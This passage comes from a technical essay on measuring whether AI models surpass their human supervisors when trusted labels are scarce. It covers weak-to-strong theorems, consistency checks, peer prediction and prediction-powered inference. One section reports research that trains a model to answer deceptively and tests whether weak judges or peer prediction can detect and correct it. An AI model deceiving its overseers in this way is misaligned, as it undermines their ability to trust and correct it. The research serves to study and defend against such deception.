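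Simulated cases also leave out what happens to the patient. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare the system's assessments with doctors' assessments. Unless the study also follows patients until it is clear what illness they had, it will score the system by the judgment of the doctors the system is meant to outperform.

### Ability and generalization past supervision

A model can be much better than people without having had to overcome their mistakes. The chess program AlphaZero learned from the results of games against itself, so it was rewarded for winning moves even if no human would have played them. Its strength proves that a machine can outperform every human player, but provides no evidence about what the same machine would do with labels that are wrong 30% of the time in a predictable way. Zhang and colleagues' models took the same kind of test, but they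 learned from the moves of weak players, so only their results help answer that question.

Suppose developers reward a language model whenever Lean accepts its proof of a theorem, and separately train it to rate research plans as human reviewers do. The model gets no reward for a proof that copies a mathematician's mistake, because Lean rejects it, but it is rewarded for copying a reviewer's mistake when it rates a plan. The developers therefore can't tell from its success with theorems whether its ratings reflect the quality of the plans or the reviewers' mistakes.

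Ability still matters, because a student can't correct a supervisor's error without some way of knowing better. The 2026 results make it more plausible that models have such knowledge in some fields. It remains uncertain whether they use it when their training rewards them for something else.

Recorded answers could settle this more directly than any test so far involving people's systematic errors. A tester could collect thousands of human guesses about the blog posts, train a model only on those guesses, and then check it on the test pairs the annotators got wrong. A model that picked the recorded author on most of those pairs would have learned more than its supervisors' labels contained. Wen and colleagues had only 48 training pairs with human labels, too few for this experiment.

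### Tasks without a checkable answer

Even that experiment would cover only tasks with recorded answers, which are not a random sample of what developers want models to do. Wen and colleagues note that rewards based on checkable answers are unavailable for most tasks. Developers can use tasks with checkable answers for training as well as testing, so models probably improve fastest on those tasks. A model that far outperforms people in mathematics may therefore have a smaller lead over them in judging policies or designing safety tests.

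One result from Wen and colleagues shows that a method can rank differently on the two kinds of task. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, one with a reward model trained on human labels and the other with a reward model trained with ICM. The version based on human labels scored higher in mathematics and coding, and the ICM version scored higher in chat and safety. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better in mathematics and coding, where people can tell more easily which answer is right.

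A developer who compared the methods only on checkable tasks would have chosen human labels for everything. It is unclear whether that would have been a mistake, because another reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, gave all the scores. The developer could instead score mathematics and code with known answers and automatic tests, but chat and safety have no recorded answers to check against.

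## Evidence that uses no trusted labels

Without gold labels, a tester can still measure how much a student's answers differ from its supervisor's labels, how often several labellers agree, whether a model contradicts itself, and whether one model's answers help predict another's. To infer true accuracy from any of these, the tester has to assume something about the errors, and the usual assumptions fail when labellers or models make the same errors.

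### Distance from the supervisor's labels

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students that improved more on their supervisors also tended to disagree with them more. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a version of this for tasks with numerical answers, with error measured by squared loss, the average squared difference between the answers and the truth.

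The student's model class is the set of rules it could learn, and training picks the rule in that set closest to the supervisor's labels. The theorem needs two conditions. The true rule must be in the class, and the class must be convex, which means that a weighted average of any two rules in it is also in it. A student that trains only a final linear layer has a convex class. Under these conditions:

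supervisor's error − student's error ≥ average squared distance between student and supervisor

The proof treats the class as a region and the supervisor's labels as a point outside it. The trained model is the point in the region nearest to those labels. At that point, the angle between the supervisor and the truth is at least 90°, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the squared distance from supervisor to model plus the squared distance from model to truth.

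For a small example, take two questions and a student that can only give the same answer to both.

| Truth | Supervisor's labels | Student's answers | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Improvement | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 6, 6 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 6 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

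The theorem's conditions hold in the first two rows. In the first row, the supervisor's labels are too high by 1 on average, and the student copies that error. The rest of the supervisor's error varies between questions, so the student can't copy it, which accounts for all of the student's improvement. In the second row, the student can copy the entire error, so it neither disagrees with the supervisor nor improves on it.

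In the last two rows, the truth lies outside the class, and the student is no better than its supervisor in one and worse in the other. The labels, the student and the distance are the same as in the first row, so a tester without gold labels can't tell these three rows apart.

Charikar and colleagues' results suggest that real tasks often break the theorem's conditions. On artificial data, the improvement matched the distance almost exactly. When the better model supervised the worse one, the distance matched the student's loss of accuracy instead. They also trained students to predict properties of molecules, with eight supervisors for each of three datasets. By the theorem, the student's error should be no higher than the supervisor's error minus the distance. The student's error is above that limit in all 24 cases, so the distance overstated the improvement. Some of the limits are negative,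 which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra error terms that appear when the truth is outside the class or the training data is limited.

In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the theorem to classification. They use cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, and an unusual training objective that reverses the roles of student and supervisor in the standard formula. Their result concerns the loss, and they point out that it guarantees nothing about accuracy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also extends the proof beyond squared loss, with the same convexity assumption.

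Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested it on four language datasets, with GPT-2 supervising three larger versions of itself. Larger students disagreed more with GPT-2 and had lower loss, but the disagreement was consistently larger than the improvement. A major reason was that the truth lay outside the class of functions the students could learn, since even students trained on gold labels still had substantial loss. The two quantities matched much better when everything was scored against the best student's answers instead of the truth, but training that student required gold labels.

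Lang and colleagues' theorems also connect a student's error on weak labels to its true error. The theorems assume that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to check this assumption, but the check needs gold labels too, because the assumption is about which labels are wrong.

### Two worlds with identical unlabelled data

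In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai prove that, in general, no analysis of data without gold labels can show whether the student has improved. Their proof constructs two worlds that look identical without those labels.

Each question has three features, u, z and v, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. In one world the true answer is ½u + v, and in the other it is −½u − v.

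| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's improvement | −1 | 3 |
| Squared distance between student and supervisor | 1 | 1 |

Because the features are independent, each squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients. In world A, the supervisor is off by 1.5u + z, so its squared error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The supervisor handles v correctly, and ignoring v adds 1 to the student's squared error. In world B, the supervisor gives v the wrong sign, so the student has a smaller error if it ignores v than if it copies the supervisor.

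A tester who has only the questions and the supervisor's labels sees the same data in both worlds. Unlimited data and any number of further students wouldn't help. Any procedure for deciding whether the student beats its supervisor will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. Li and Cai's example also includes a second supervisor, for which the results are reversed, so comparing the two supervisors doesn't help either.

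Disagreements between supervisors can show how their errors differ, but not what error they share. Adding any pattern to the truth and subtracting the same pattern from every supervisor's error would leave all the labels unchanged.

The example shows only that such pairs of worlds exist. Real tasks may not resemble them, and extra knowledge can rule out one of the two worlds. For a student with a linear class, Li and Cai derive the range of possible improvements over the supervisor, given a limit on how far the truth lies outside the class. It follows that the student must be better than its supervisor if the distance from the best rule in its class to the truth is less than half the distance between student and supervisor. (Both distances are square roots of the averages used above.) In the two-question example, student and supervisor are 2 apart, so this guarantee requires the best rule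 to be less than 1 from the truth. The best rule is what the student would learn from unlimited gold labels, so measuring its distance from the truth also requires gold labels.

Gold labels settle the matter because only one number is missing:

improvement = average of supervisor² − average of student² − 2M

Here M is the average of the true answer multiplied by the difference between the supervisor's label and the student's answer. In the example, the improvement is 6 − 5 − 2M, and M is 1 in world A and −1 in world B. A single gold label would distinguish the two worlds, because their true answers are opposites. Real cases need more gold labels, and the number needed grows with the noise in the labels and the inverse square of the improvement's size.

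The number of gold labels needed also depends on how different the supervisors are. In simulations, Li and Cai counted the labels needed to determine, with 90% reliability, which supervisors in a group their students outperformed. When every supervisor lacked the same information, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for anywhere from 2 to 256 supervisors. When each lacked different information, the number rose from 175 to 749.

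### Accuracy inferred from agreement

Latent-class methods treat the true answer as a hidden variable and infer each labeller's accuracy from how often the labellers agree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives the standard procedure. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each labeller's error rates from that guess. It then guesses the answers again, giving more weight to labellers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

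The simplest case, with three labellers and yes-or-no questions, needs no repetition. Suppose that each labeller is equally accurate on both kinds of question and that their errors are independent. If two labellers have accuracies p₁ and p₂, then:

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three labellers give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, one solution is 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, so the tester also has to assume that the labellers are right more often than not.

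Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two medical tests can be enough to estimate the tests' error rates without a trusted diagnosis, if doctors use both tests in two populations and the disease is more common in one than in the other. Each population gives three independent frequencies, so there are six in total, as many as there are unknowns: two error rates for each test and the disease rate in each population. The method assumes that the tests' errors are independent and that each test's error rates are the same in both populations.

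A shared misconception can break the independence assumption without showing in the data. Suppose that 30% of the questions have an obvious answer that is wrong, and that A, B and C give the obvious answer on a random 90%, 80% and 70% of all questions. They agree with one another exactly as often as before, so the method returns the same accuracies. Now suppose a fourth model agrees with A on 66% of questions, with B on 62% and with C on 58%.

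| | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy if the obvious answer is always right | True accuracy if it is wrong on 30% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Model | 70% | 70% | 100% |

In the last column, the model is always right, but the method ranks it equal with the worst labeller. The method's accuracy estimate is actually a measure of how often each labeller gives the obvious answer. Xu and colleagues' certificate, which also relies on agreement between annotators, fails under the same kind of misconception.

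Even where the labellers' errors are nearly independent, latent-class methods may not add much. Lang and colleagues cite evidence that most methods for combining weak labelling rules do not significantly outperform a majority vote once a final model has been trained on the combined labels. Li and Cai find that their version of the independence assumption, with at least three supervisors, reduces the choice between supervisors to one unknown number. This still doesn't show whether a student has improved on any of them.

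### Contradictions

A model that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, whatever the truth is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to test models whose answers people can't check one by one. They chose groups of questions whose true answers must obey a rule that people can verify, and looked for answers that broke it.

One program tested with consistency checks was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning. On 200,000 such positions, the program's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting it search eight times as many moves reduced failures on the checks by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.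 In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning, which fell to 0% after Black played the move the program recommended.

Fluri and colleagues also asked language models to forecast events. The table gives the share of tests on which the models strongly violated each rule.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
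| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals change in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In a third test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but didn't refuse when the same suspect had a worse criminal record.

Consistency violations can put an upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and their negations, and contradicts itself on 10% of the pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so its true accuracy is at most 95%. The check doesn't show which answer is wrong, and passing it doesn't put a lower limit on accuracy. The copying model in the worked example could pass perfectly and still repeat 285 of its supervisor's errors, because people who believe something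 false usually also deny its opposite. Fluri and colleagues likewise warn that finding no violations doesn't mean there are no errors. A chess program that rated every position as equal would pass all their chess checks.

A consistency check can therefore favour the worse forecaster. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, but most people think it likely. One forecaster gives an 80% chance that it happens and a 20% chance that it doesn't. Another gives 35% and 55%, which add up to only 90%. The first forecaster is consistent but has an expected squared error of 0.46, compared with about 0.22 for the second, averaged over the two questions.

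Consistency could still be a useful guide if more consistent forecasters are usually more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this with ten consistency rules. They treated a model's forecasts as betting prices and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting contradictions. For example, if a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the US presidency, a trader can profit by betting against both. They compared this guaranteed profit with each model's Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts once the outcomes are known.

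On questions from forecasting sites, the correlation between inconsistency and error ranged from 0.14 to 0.92, depending on the rule. On questions generated from news articles, it ranged from −0.36 to 0.75. The most informative rules involved conditional probabilities. All ten rules together gave correlations of 0.62 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Part of the correlation arises because better models tend to do better across tasks, since the models' error rates on college-level MMLU questions also correlated with their forecasting errors (0.55 and 0.38, respectively).

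The correlation between consistency and accuracy might not hold if developers optimized for consistency. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules. The forecasts became more consistent on those rules, but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. The researchers also note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies three of the ten rules.

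Newer models do well on some consistency checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two checks that compare possible outcomes of the same event. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, find that forecasting systems that rival human experts still give contradictory forecasts for related events. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set can make them less accurate. Yuan and colleagues' method instead works on the reasoning behind each forecast. With a forecaster based on GPT-5.1, it reduced inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, so consistency and accuracy can improve together. Measuring the gain in accuracy required recorded outcomes.

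### Answers that help to predict other answers

Peer prediction, a method from economics, pays people for answers that help to predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model estimates how likely one participant's answer (the target) is, first without and then with another participant's answer (the source) to read. Qiu and colleagues call this separate model the expert, but it can be much weaker than the participants, so "predictor" is a clearer name. The source's score is:

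log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If reading the source's answer raises the predictor's estimate from 20% to 40%, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. If the estimate falls to 10%, the source scores −0.69. Each participant takes each role in turn.

The method's main theorem assumes that all the models share the same expectations about how their answers are related. Under this assumption, no participant can expect to gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. A second theorem relaxes the assumption when there are many varied participants and predictors. In both theorems, an honest answer reports what the participant believes, whether or not the belief is true.

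Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters, and worked better than rewarding the model based on a 7-billion-parameter judge's verdicts. In other tests, judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with predictors over 100 times smaller than the participants. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor relies more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer makes its predictions worse and gets a lower score.

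These experiments mostly tested deception by models that could have answered better, which is a different problem from a shared false belief. Suppose the predictor expects each participant to answer "yes" with a probability of 60%, rising to 75% after it reads another participant's "yes". Its estimate must then fall to 37.5% after it reads a "no". Three participants share a misconception and answer "yes", and the fourth correctly answers "no". Averaged over comparisons with the other participants, the fourth scores −0.47, while the three who are wrong score about −0.01 each.

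Longer answers might help the predictor. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a correct answer that explains the likely mistake could help the predictor anticipate wrong answers. They used written reasoning of 300 to 1,000 words, but did not separately test questions on which most participants share a false belief.

The closest test varied how many of four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, honest participants scored higher than deceptive ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a smaller predictor, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the method merely rewards answers that resemble the majority's. It still worked with participants from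 different model families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

The scores track accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average score and true accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where more accurate answers tended to score lower. Shared misconceptions could explain this negative correlation, but Qiu and colleagues did not establish the cause.

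How well the score tracks correctness also depends on the predictor. For individual answers, the correlation between the two was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter predictor and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on a small set of tasks with gold labels and keeping the best. The scoring itself then uses no trusted labels, but the tester has to assume that a predictor chosen on questions people can answer will also work on questions they can't.

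## Measurements that add a small number of trusted labels

A few gold labels can supply information that unlabelled data lacks, as Li and Cai's anchor labels do. An expert may need hours to label a single hard question, so a tester who already has the supervisor's labels for the whole test has to choose which questions an expert should check.

### Adjudicating only the disagreements

A natural choice is to have an adjudicator settle the questions on which the model and the supervisor disagree, and to assume both are right where they agree. The table shows the results for the worked example if the adjudicator is always right.

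| | Copying model | True-rule model |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the supervisor | 50 | 340 |
| Disagreements on which the model is right | 15 | 270 |
| Model's accuracy after adjudication | 96.5% | 93% |
| Model's true accuracy | 68% | 90% |
| Supervisor's accuracy after adjudication | 98.5% | 73% |
| Supervisor's true accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Model's lead over the supervisor | −2 points | +20 points |

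Every adjudicated accuracy is too high by the share of shared errors (r), which is 28.5 points for the copying model and 3 points for the true-rule model. Because r differs so much between the two models, their adjudicated accuracies still put the copying model ahead. When a model is compared with the supervisor, r raises both accuracies equally, so the model's lead over the supervisor is exactly right. Subtracting the copying model's lead from the true-rule model's lead gives 22 points, the true gap between the two models.

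The adjudicator doesn't have to see all 340 disagreements. In a random sample of 50, the true-rule model would be right on about 40. The 95% confidence interval for its share of all the disagreements then runs from 67% to 89%, so it is clearly right more often than the supervisor. On a two-choice test, if w is the share of disagreements on which the model is right:

lead = (1 − A)(2w − 1)

With A at 66%, the interval for w implies a lead of about 12 to 26 points. A tester who drew random questions from the whole test would need about 200 to measure the lead as precisely, because 66% of them would be agreements, which don't affect the lead.

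Fifty labels are enough here because the model is right in 80% of the disagreements. A split closer to even would require many more. The table gives the approximate number of adjudications needed for a 90% chance that the 95% interval excludes an even split.

| Share of disagreements on which the model is right | Adjudications needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 25 |
| 70% | 62 |
| 60% | 260 |
| 55% | 1,050 |

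### A key corrected for one model

If an answer key is corrected only where one model disagreed with it, reusing the key favors that model. Suppose the tester corrects the key wherever the adjudicator found it wrong after a disagreement with the true-rule model. This repairs 270 of the 300 errors. The true-rule model shares the other 30, so it gets a point for each and scores 93%, although its true accuracy is 90%. Another model with the same true accuracy, but with errors independent of the first model's, would score only 87.6% on the same key.

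The effect is much larger if the tester starts from the copying model. Its disagreements expose only 15 errors. On the resulting key, the copying model scores 96.5% and the true-rule model scores about 67%.

The tester can fix this by adjudicating every question on which any compared model disagrees with the supervisor. That means about 373 questions if the two models' errors are independent. The true-rule model would then score about 93% and the copying model about 71%. Both scores would still be too high, but by the same amount, because both models share the errors left in the key. A model added later would not get the same increase, so the tester would have to adjudicate its disagreements with the supervisor too.

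### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers argued about the same procedure in the 1990s. New chlamydia tests that amplified the bacterium's DNA could detect infections that the older reference tests missed. Studies that used an older test as the reference counted those detections as false positives. Researchers therefore used a third test, the resolver, when the first two disagreed, and corrected the reference result when the resolver contradicted it. They called this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Hadgu criticized it in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (*The Lancet*, 1996), and several replies and counter-replies followed.

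The critics pointed out that resolving disagreements can only raise the new test's score. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) describes part of the dispute as whether this upward bias roughly cancels the bias from errors in the reference, which usually makes a new test look worse. The paper shows that neither the original figure nor the resolved one is always closer to the truth. In the worked example, adjudication moves the true-rule model's score from 66% to 93%, much closer to its true accuracy of 90%, but moves the copying model's score from 95% to 96.5%, further from its true accuracy of 68%.

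The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical tests, advised against the practice in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In the guidance's example, a new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A perfect resolver shows that the new test is right on eight of the nine disagreements, which raises the "apparent" agreement to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the 211 patients they agree on, so the new test's true accuracy is 96.4%. The FDA adds that even using a coin flip as the resolver would raise the apparent agreement. In this example, it would rise to about 98% on average.

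Resolving the disagreements is enough to show how much more accurate the new test is overall. The new test correctly classifies eight of the disputed patients and the old one correctly classifies one, so the difference is 7 out of 220, or 3.2 percentage points, whatever the truth about the other patients. According to the guidance, resolving disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not how much more often. That is too strong for overall accuracy, but it holds for sensitivity, the share of infected people whom a test detects. Both tests missed the same six infected patients, so a researcher who checked only the disagreements would not know how many infected patients there were.

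*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review from 2019, reports that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. Some studies still investigate disagreements but exclude the findings from their main performance estimates. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, for example, reports its discrepancy tests separately and calculates performance from the results before those tests.

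### Random gold labels with many supervisor labels

A tester can avoid this bias by collecting gold labels for a random sample of all the questions, agreements included. The simplest estimate of a model's true accuracy is then its score on that sample, which makes no use of the supervisor's labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a way to use both in 2023, called prediction-powered inference (PPI). For a test score it works like this:

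estimated accuracy = (agreement score on the many questions without gold labels) + (gold score − agreement score on the sample with gold labels)

The second part measures how far the supervisor's labels distort the score. Each correction in the sample adds to this part and each shared error subtracts from it, so it estimates q − r. PPI therefore solves A = a − q + r for a, using gold labels to estimate q − r.

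Suppose the worked example's error rates hold on a very large test, and a tester gets gold labels for 200 random questions. For the true-rule model, the sample should contain about 54 corrections (27%) and 6 shared errors (3%), so the estimate is 66 + 27 − 3, or 90%. For the copying model, the sample should contain about 3 corrections (1.5%) and 57 shared errors (28.5%), so the estimate is 95 + 1.5 − 28.5, or 68%. PPI is right on average for both models, whether or not their errors are independent of the supervisor's.

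An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise. The next table gives the 95% margin of error with 200 gold labels. In the third case, the model is right half the time, and the supervisor scoring it makes random errors on 5% of questions.

| | Gold labels alone | PPI | PPI with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-rule model | ± 4.2 points | ± 6.8 points | ± 4.0 points |
| Copying model | ± 6.5 points | ± 6.6 points | ± 6.4 points |
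| Weak model, accurate supervisor | ± 6.9 points | ± 3.1 points | ± 3.0 points |

For the true-rule model, PPI is worse than ignoring the supervisor. The supervisor makes three times as many mistakes as the model, and estimating their effect adds more noise than the extra labels remove. A later version of PPI deals with this by taking a weighted average of the two estimates:

λ × (PPI estimate) + (1 − λ) × (score on gold labels alone)

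The best weight λ depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated. With a very large test set, it is 0.16 for the true-rule model, 0.4 for the copying model and 0.9 for the weak one. With the best weight, PPI is never less precise than gold labels alone, but for the true-rule model it is hardly more precise.

### Why the supervisor's labels save so little

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this is a general problem. They consider any judge that marks a model's answers right or wrong, and ask how many gold labels the judge's verdicts can replace. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the verdicts multiply the effective number of gold labels by at most:

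τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

This is about 1.07 for the true-rule model, 1.04 for the copying model and 5.3 for the weak model. Their main result is that τ can't exceed 2 when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. In that case, a tester who would need 1,000 gold labels without the judge still needs at least 500, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the tester picks the gold-labelled questions at random, and that the judge is right at least half the time. It covers every unbiased method that uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions. On a two-choice test, a judge that uses the supervisor's labels is right exactly as often as the supervisor, so the limit applies whenever the model is at least as accurate as its supervisor.

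In their proof, Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, which gives the lowest variance any unbiased estimate can have, to show that no method beats PPI with the best weight. They then search for the kind of judge that maximizes ρ². An example close to that best case shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose a model gets 10 of 1,000 questions wrong. The judge also makes 10 mistakes, but in the most helpful way, rejecting all 10 wrong answers along with 10 right ones. The tester then knows that the other 980 answers are right, but a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. About half of the original uncertainty remains, and τ is 1.98.

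Shared errors make the judge much less useful than this. Dorner and colleagues also consider a two-choice test on which the model is right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions too. The judge then shares every mistake the model makes, so it never rejects a wrong answer, and τ is at most 1.125. Uncorrected scores rank such models in reverse order of true accuracy. If the judge is a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 90%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 75%.

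Dorner and colleagues had language models judge one another on MMLU. They used the benchmark's answers as gold labels, so errors in its key could affect the results slightly. When Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate, supplied the labels instead, the ten best models were ranked badly out of order. A simulated judge that was only 60% accurate but made random errors kept the ranking almost intact.

The possible savings were usually well below the limit. On MMLU, τ stayed under 2 unless one of the best models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts in choosing the better of two chatbot replies, τ stayed below 2 for every model, though it came close for some. On TruthfulQA, τ was below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, τ was still below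 2 for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, and slightly above 2 for Llama-3 70B. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a tester uses.

The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because a judge can then be right more often than the model it judges. The limit also concerns one model's accuracy on random questions. The 50 adjudicated disagreements were as useful as about 200 random gold labels because they measured only the model's lead over the supervisor and the tester chose which questions to check.

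### Choosing which questions to check

Choosing which questions get gold labels can also help measure accuracy itself. The tester can give some questions a higher chance of being selected, then weight each result by the inverse of that chance, so a question with a 10% chance counts ten times as much as one that is certain to be selected. The estimate is unbiased as long as every question has some chance of selection. Discrepant analysis doesn't meet this condition because it never selects questions on which the model and the test label agree.

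Dividing the test into groups does not help much. Dorner and colleagues analyzed the 57 subjects in MMLU separately, because a judge that is weaker overall might be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged two better models, τ stayed below 2 in every subject. Even when the better models judged GPT-4, τ exceeded 2 in only six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama 3.1 405B.

*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes methods that decide during the evaluation which questions need gold labels, including one that uses a language model's stated confidence. Relying on confidence is risky when the main worry is a shared misconception, because a model may be very confident in a wrong answer. The weights still make the estimate right on average, but a confident mistake that had little chance of being selected gets a large weight when it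 is selected, which makes the estimate less precise.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to ranking models. It shows that the rate of human checks could fall towards zero if the judge were perfect, but that people must keep checking an imperfect judge to get reliable results. A better judge lowers the rate of checks needed for a given precision.

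Better selection helps little unless the tester also corrects the judge's bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested the two separately and together on finding the top few items in a ranking. With a Llama judge and a fixed query budget, the method with neither found 50% of the true top items. Better selection alone raised this to 51%, bias correction alone to 61%, and both together to 82%.

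### A plan that checks agreements too

The FDA's first choice is to compare a new test with the reference standard, the best available method of diagnosis, on every patient. Where that is impractical, it recommends using the standard on only some of them. One of its two examples is to check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. With that design, the estimate for a two-choice or multiple-choice test is:

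a = A × (share of checked agreements that are right) + (1 − A) × (share of checked disagreements on which the model is right)

Hawkins and colleagues derived the standard errors for this kind of design in medical testing. In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, 800 resolver tests, spread over specimens where the two tests agreed and specimens where they disagreed, gave the same precision as about 1,450 resolver tests on random specimens. The estimated sensitivity of the new test was 95.6%, compared with 90% when they treated the older test as correct.

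With 200 gold labels, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Have the adjudicator answer 50 random disagreements and 50 random agreements, without seeing the model's or the supervisor's answers.
2. Use the disagreements to determine whether the model outperforms the supervisor.
3. Use the agreements to estimate how many errors the two share.
4. Spend the other 100 labels on whichever group contributes more to the uncertainty.

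For the copying model, the first 50 agreements would include about 15 shared errors. The interval for their share of all agreements would run from 19% to 44%, enough to show that the 95% score is not a usable measure of accuracy. The first step would already have covered all 50 disagreements, so the remaining labels would go to agreements. The final estimate would be 68%, plus or minus about 7 points.

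For the true-rule model, only two or three of the first 50 agreements would be wrong. The best split of the 200 labels is about half on agreements and half on disagreements. This split estimates the model's accuracy at 90%, within about 4 points, and its lead over the supervisor at 20 points, within about 5. With 200 random labels, the margin would be only slightly wider for accuracy but would grow to about 8 points for the lead.

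Finding no errors in a sample of agreements doesn't prove that there are no shared errors. If 100 checked agreements are all correct, up to about 3% of the rest could still be wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks.

All these calculations assume that the adjudicator is right. Occasional random errors have little effect. If the adjudicator is wrong on a random 5% of questions, the true-rule model's lead appears to be 18 points instead of 20. Errors shared with the supervisor distort the measurement much more, as the next table shows. In each row, the adjudicator's only errors are ones the supervisor also makes, and the model corrects 90% of them.

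| Supervisor's errors that the adjudicator shares | Model's apparent accuracy | Supervisor's apparent accuracy | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| 100 of 300 | 82% | 80% | +2 points |
| 150 of 300 | 78% | 85% | −7 points |

An adjudicator who shares half of the supervisor's errors is 85% accurate, against the supervisor's 70%, but still ranks the model and the supervisor in the wrong order. Checking the items on which the model and the supervisor agree doesn't help, because the adjudicator approves the errors that all three share. More labels from the same adjudicator would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

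A tester can check the adjudicator by including some questions on which a proof, experiment or recorded outcome has shown the supervisor to be wrong, and counting how often the adjudicator gives the supervisor's answer. The result is useful for other questions only if the adjudicator shares the supervisor's errors about as often on them, and the tester can't check that where no such evidence exists.
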